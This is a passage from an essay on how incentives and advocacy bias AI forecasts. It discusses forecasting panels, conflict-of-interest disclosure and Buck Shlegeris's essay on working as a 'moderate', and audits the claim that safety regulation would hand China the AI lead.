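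The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that the same panel members made nine months apart about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. This is a hopeful result, because we would expect much the same from people who start with different views and interpret the news in the same way. Nobody had asked them to defend a side, which may have helped them converge.

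Someone committed to a position can defeat an adversarial collaboration by agreeing only to tests that would not affect their main belief. They can also take part politely, summarise everyone's arguments, and keep the same opinion.

### Separate forecasting from advocacy

Someone who has already recommended a pause or a chip ban has a reason to make forecasts that support it. One remedy is to have different people make the forecasts and the recommendations. Where that is impossible, an analyst can at least publish the forecast before recommending a policy, and disclose any money or loyalty that might have influenced the forecast.

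Independent forecasters can also be wrong. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Both groups also expected green technology to advance faster than it has. This record is not a reason to dismiss sceptics, though, because across the 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be in the long run.

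Bias can also enter when a forecast is reported. In 2025 the institute announced that experts gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expected share can differ from a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent likely to win the election. Because the wording of the question was public, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were able to notice the error, and the institute corrected its report (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

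Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also complained that an institute blog post about AI's forecasting ability left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment's business depends on human superforecasters, so it had a reason to object, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the post with the report.

The panel also offers a rough test of whether employment shapes forecasts. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy specialists with one another. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This counts against the idea that people in the AI industry generally expect faster progress because they are paid to. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google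 DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the heads of such companies had publicly predicted much faster progress than the panel did.

Disclosing a stake can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt the listener had been warned. Listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough. So when a writer discloses owning Nvidia shares, readers should check the argument or find another source, because discounting the writer's estimate a little may not be enough.

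### Choose work that corrects you

Arguing a case for years may change what people believe, so they can try to choose work that helps them reason honestly. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues that his own job does this. He works at Redwood Research, outside the AI companies, and tries to persuade them to adopt fairly undemanding safety measures. He contrasts such "moderates" with "radicals" like Pause AI and MIRI, who want burdensome restrictions and mostly have to persuade politicians and the public.

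He mainly argues that company staff know a great deal about AI and will notice if he bluffs. He makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. He also doesn't need to go viral or sound more confident than he is, and he expects some of these conversations to change his mind. He thinks radicals spend their days on what will get an uninformed audience's attention, and tend to become careless. He adds that none of this shows that moderates are right, and that working inside an AI company also carries "substantial risks".

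Yudkowsky replied under the essay that moderates are selected for believing moderate-sounding things, whether or not they are true. His main example was an influential 2020 report whose median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, which he considers absurd in retrospect. Others pointed out that Shlegeris was defending moderate methods, which don't require moderate beliefs. One added that the report gave about a 25 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040, while Yudkowsky's own statements at the time seemed to imply about 50 percent, which is not a large disagreement by the standards of the field.

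Other critics raised stronger objections. One said that nearly all these advantages would be even greater for a physicist, so the essay might be favoring an easier question, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Finding a cheap measure that a company will accept is easier than working out how the world should govern AI. Another critic accepted that company staff give useful feedback, but said that it reflects reality as the staff see it. Someone who needs their agreement will gradually stop questioning what they take for granted, and someone who becomes their friend will find it hard to keep thinking that they are doing something terrible.

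Research on accountability supports both sides. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify their views makes people think more carefully when the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, and when its views are unknown. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift toward it. AI company staff are well informed, but Shlegeris knows roughly what they think. The pause campaigner also knows what the audience thinks, since supporters at a rally have already made up their minds, and they lack the staff's expertise.

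Nobody has measured which job is better for a person's judgement, and Shlegeris was describing his own favourably. A campaigner could get some of the same benefit by regularly explaining the case for a pause to engineers who disagree. If Shlegeris showed his private arguments to people who distrust the companies, he could get some of the scrutiny he lacks.

### An audit of one argument

"Regulation would hand China the lead" is a good argument to practise on, because people use it against nearly every proposal. Suppose a proposal would require American companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The argument then depends on four premises: testing would slow American companies, the delay would be longer than their lead, China would not slow down too, and losing the lead would be worse than whatever the tests prevent.

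Considering the opposite reveals ways regulation could protect the US lead. A rule that makes labs guard their models better would hinder theft, and one that holds back a release would keep Chinese companies from distilling the model. Export controls are also regulation, and Anthropic expects them to lengthen the lead. "Regulation" is therefore too broad a term, and the argument has to be about rules that slow labs down.

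An analyst can reverse the case by asking someone who fears a two-month delay for testing whether they support other measures that would gain America two months, such as refusing to sell China the H200 chip. Huang and Sacks would say that sales keep China dependent on American technology. That answer is coherent, but they should then estimate how many months the sales would take off America's lead. Supporters of testing who say two months make no difference to the race should likewise explain why two months of testing would make so much difference to safety.

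Each side should be able to name a drawback of its own position. An opponent of a safety rule can admit that a company might release something dangerous without it, and a supporter can admit that the rule will delay some useful models and that small companies will struggle most with the paperwork.

Setting a threshold requires defining "the lead." State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* asks whether a Chinese model will reach first place on a major public leaderboard and stay there long enough to change opinion. Replacing "long enough to change opinion" with "for three months" would make this a usable test. But a Chinese model might pass it with or without American regulation, so both sides should also write down how likely they think that is in each case.

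Opponents could work together on the length of the delay, which is the easiest premise to measure. They could agree on a set of tests, commit to accepting the result, and have a few companies log how many days the tests add to a release. An independent panel could then forecast the American lead with and without the rule, much as the institute's experts forecast catastrophe under slow and rapid progress.

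Everyone who supplies the existing numbers has a stake in the debate. Andreessen Horowitz, which used this argument against California's bill, invests in AI companies. Anthropic's figure of a 12-to-24-month lead depends on policies it is lobbying for, and Lifland, whose model shows that short waiting periods lose little time, wants a much longer slowdown. People can also choose work that corrects their thinking. Lobbyists who repeat the slogan to legislators get little correction, because they rarely hear from the engineers who run safety tests and know how long the tests take.

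The rest is mostly arithmetic. If a rule slows American labs by a fixed percentage, and Chinese labs keep up the pace that American labs would have had without it, the rule gradually uses up the American lead, which Asia Society estimates at two or three months.

| American slowdown | A two-month lead lasts | A three-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 months | 60 months |
| 10% | 20 months | 30 months |
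| 25% | 8 months | 12 months |

The argument fails against a light testing rule for the next few years, the period that people who expect AGI soon care about most. It is much stronger against the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, enough to use up most or all of the present lead if China had no similar rule. If the gap has effectively closed already, as State of AI reports from Stanford's figures, the US has no lead to lose, but even a light rule could put China slightly ahead.

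The last premise is still unsupported, because the audit has produced no evidence about how bad it would be to fall behind. Someone who accepts that America would lose its lead by waiting 90 days still has to compare that loss with the danger the wait would reduce, and the break-even calculation showed that the comparison could easily go either way.
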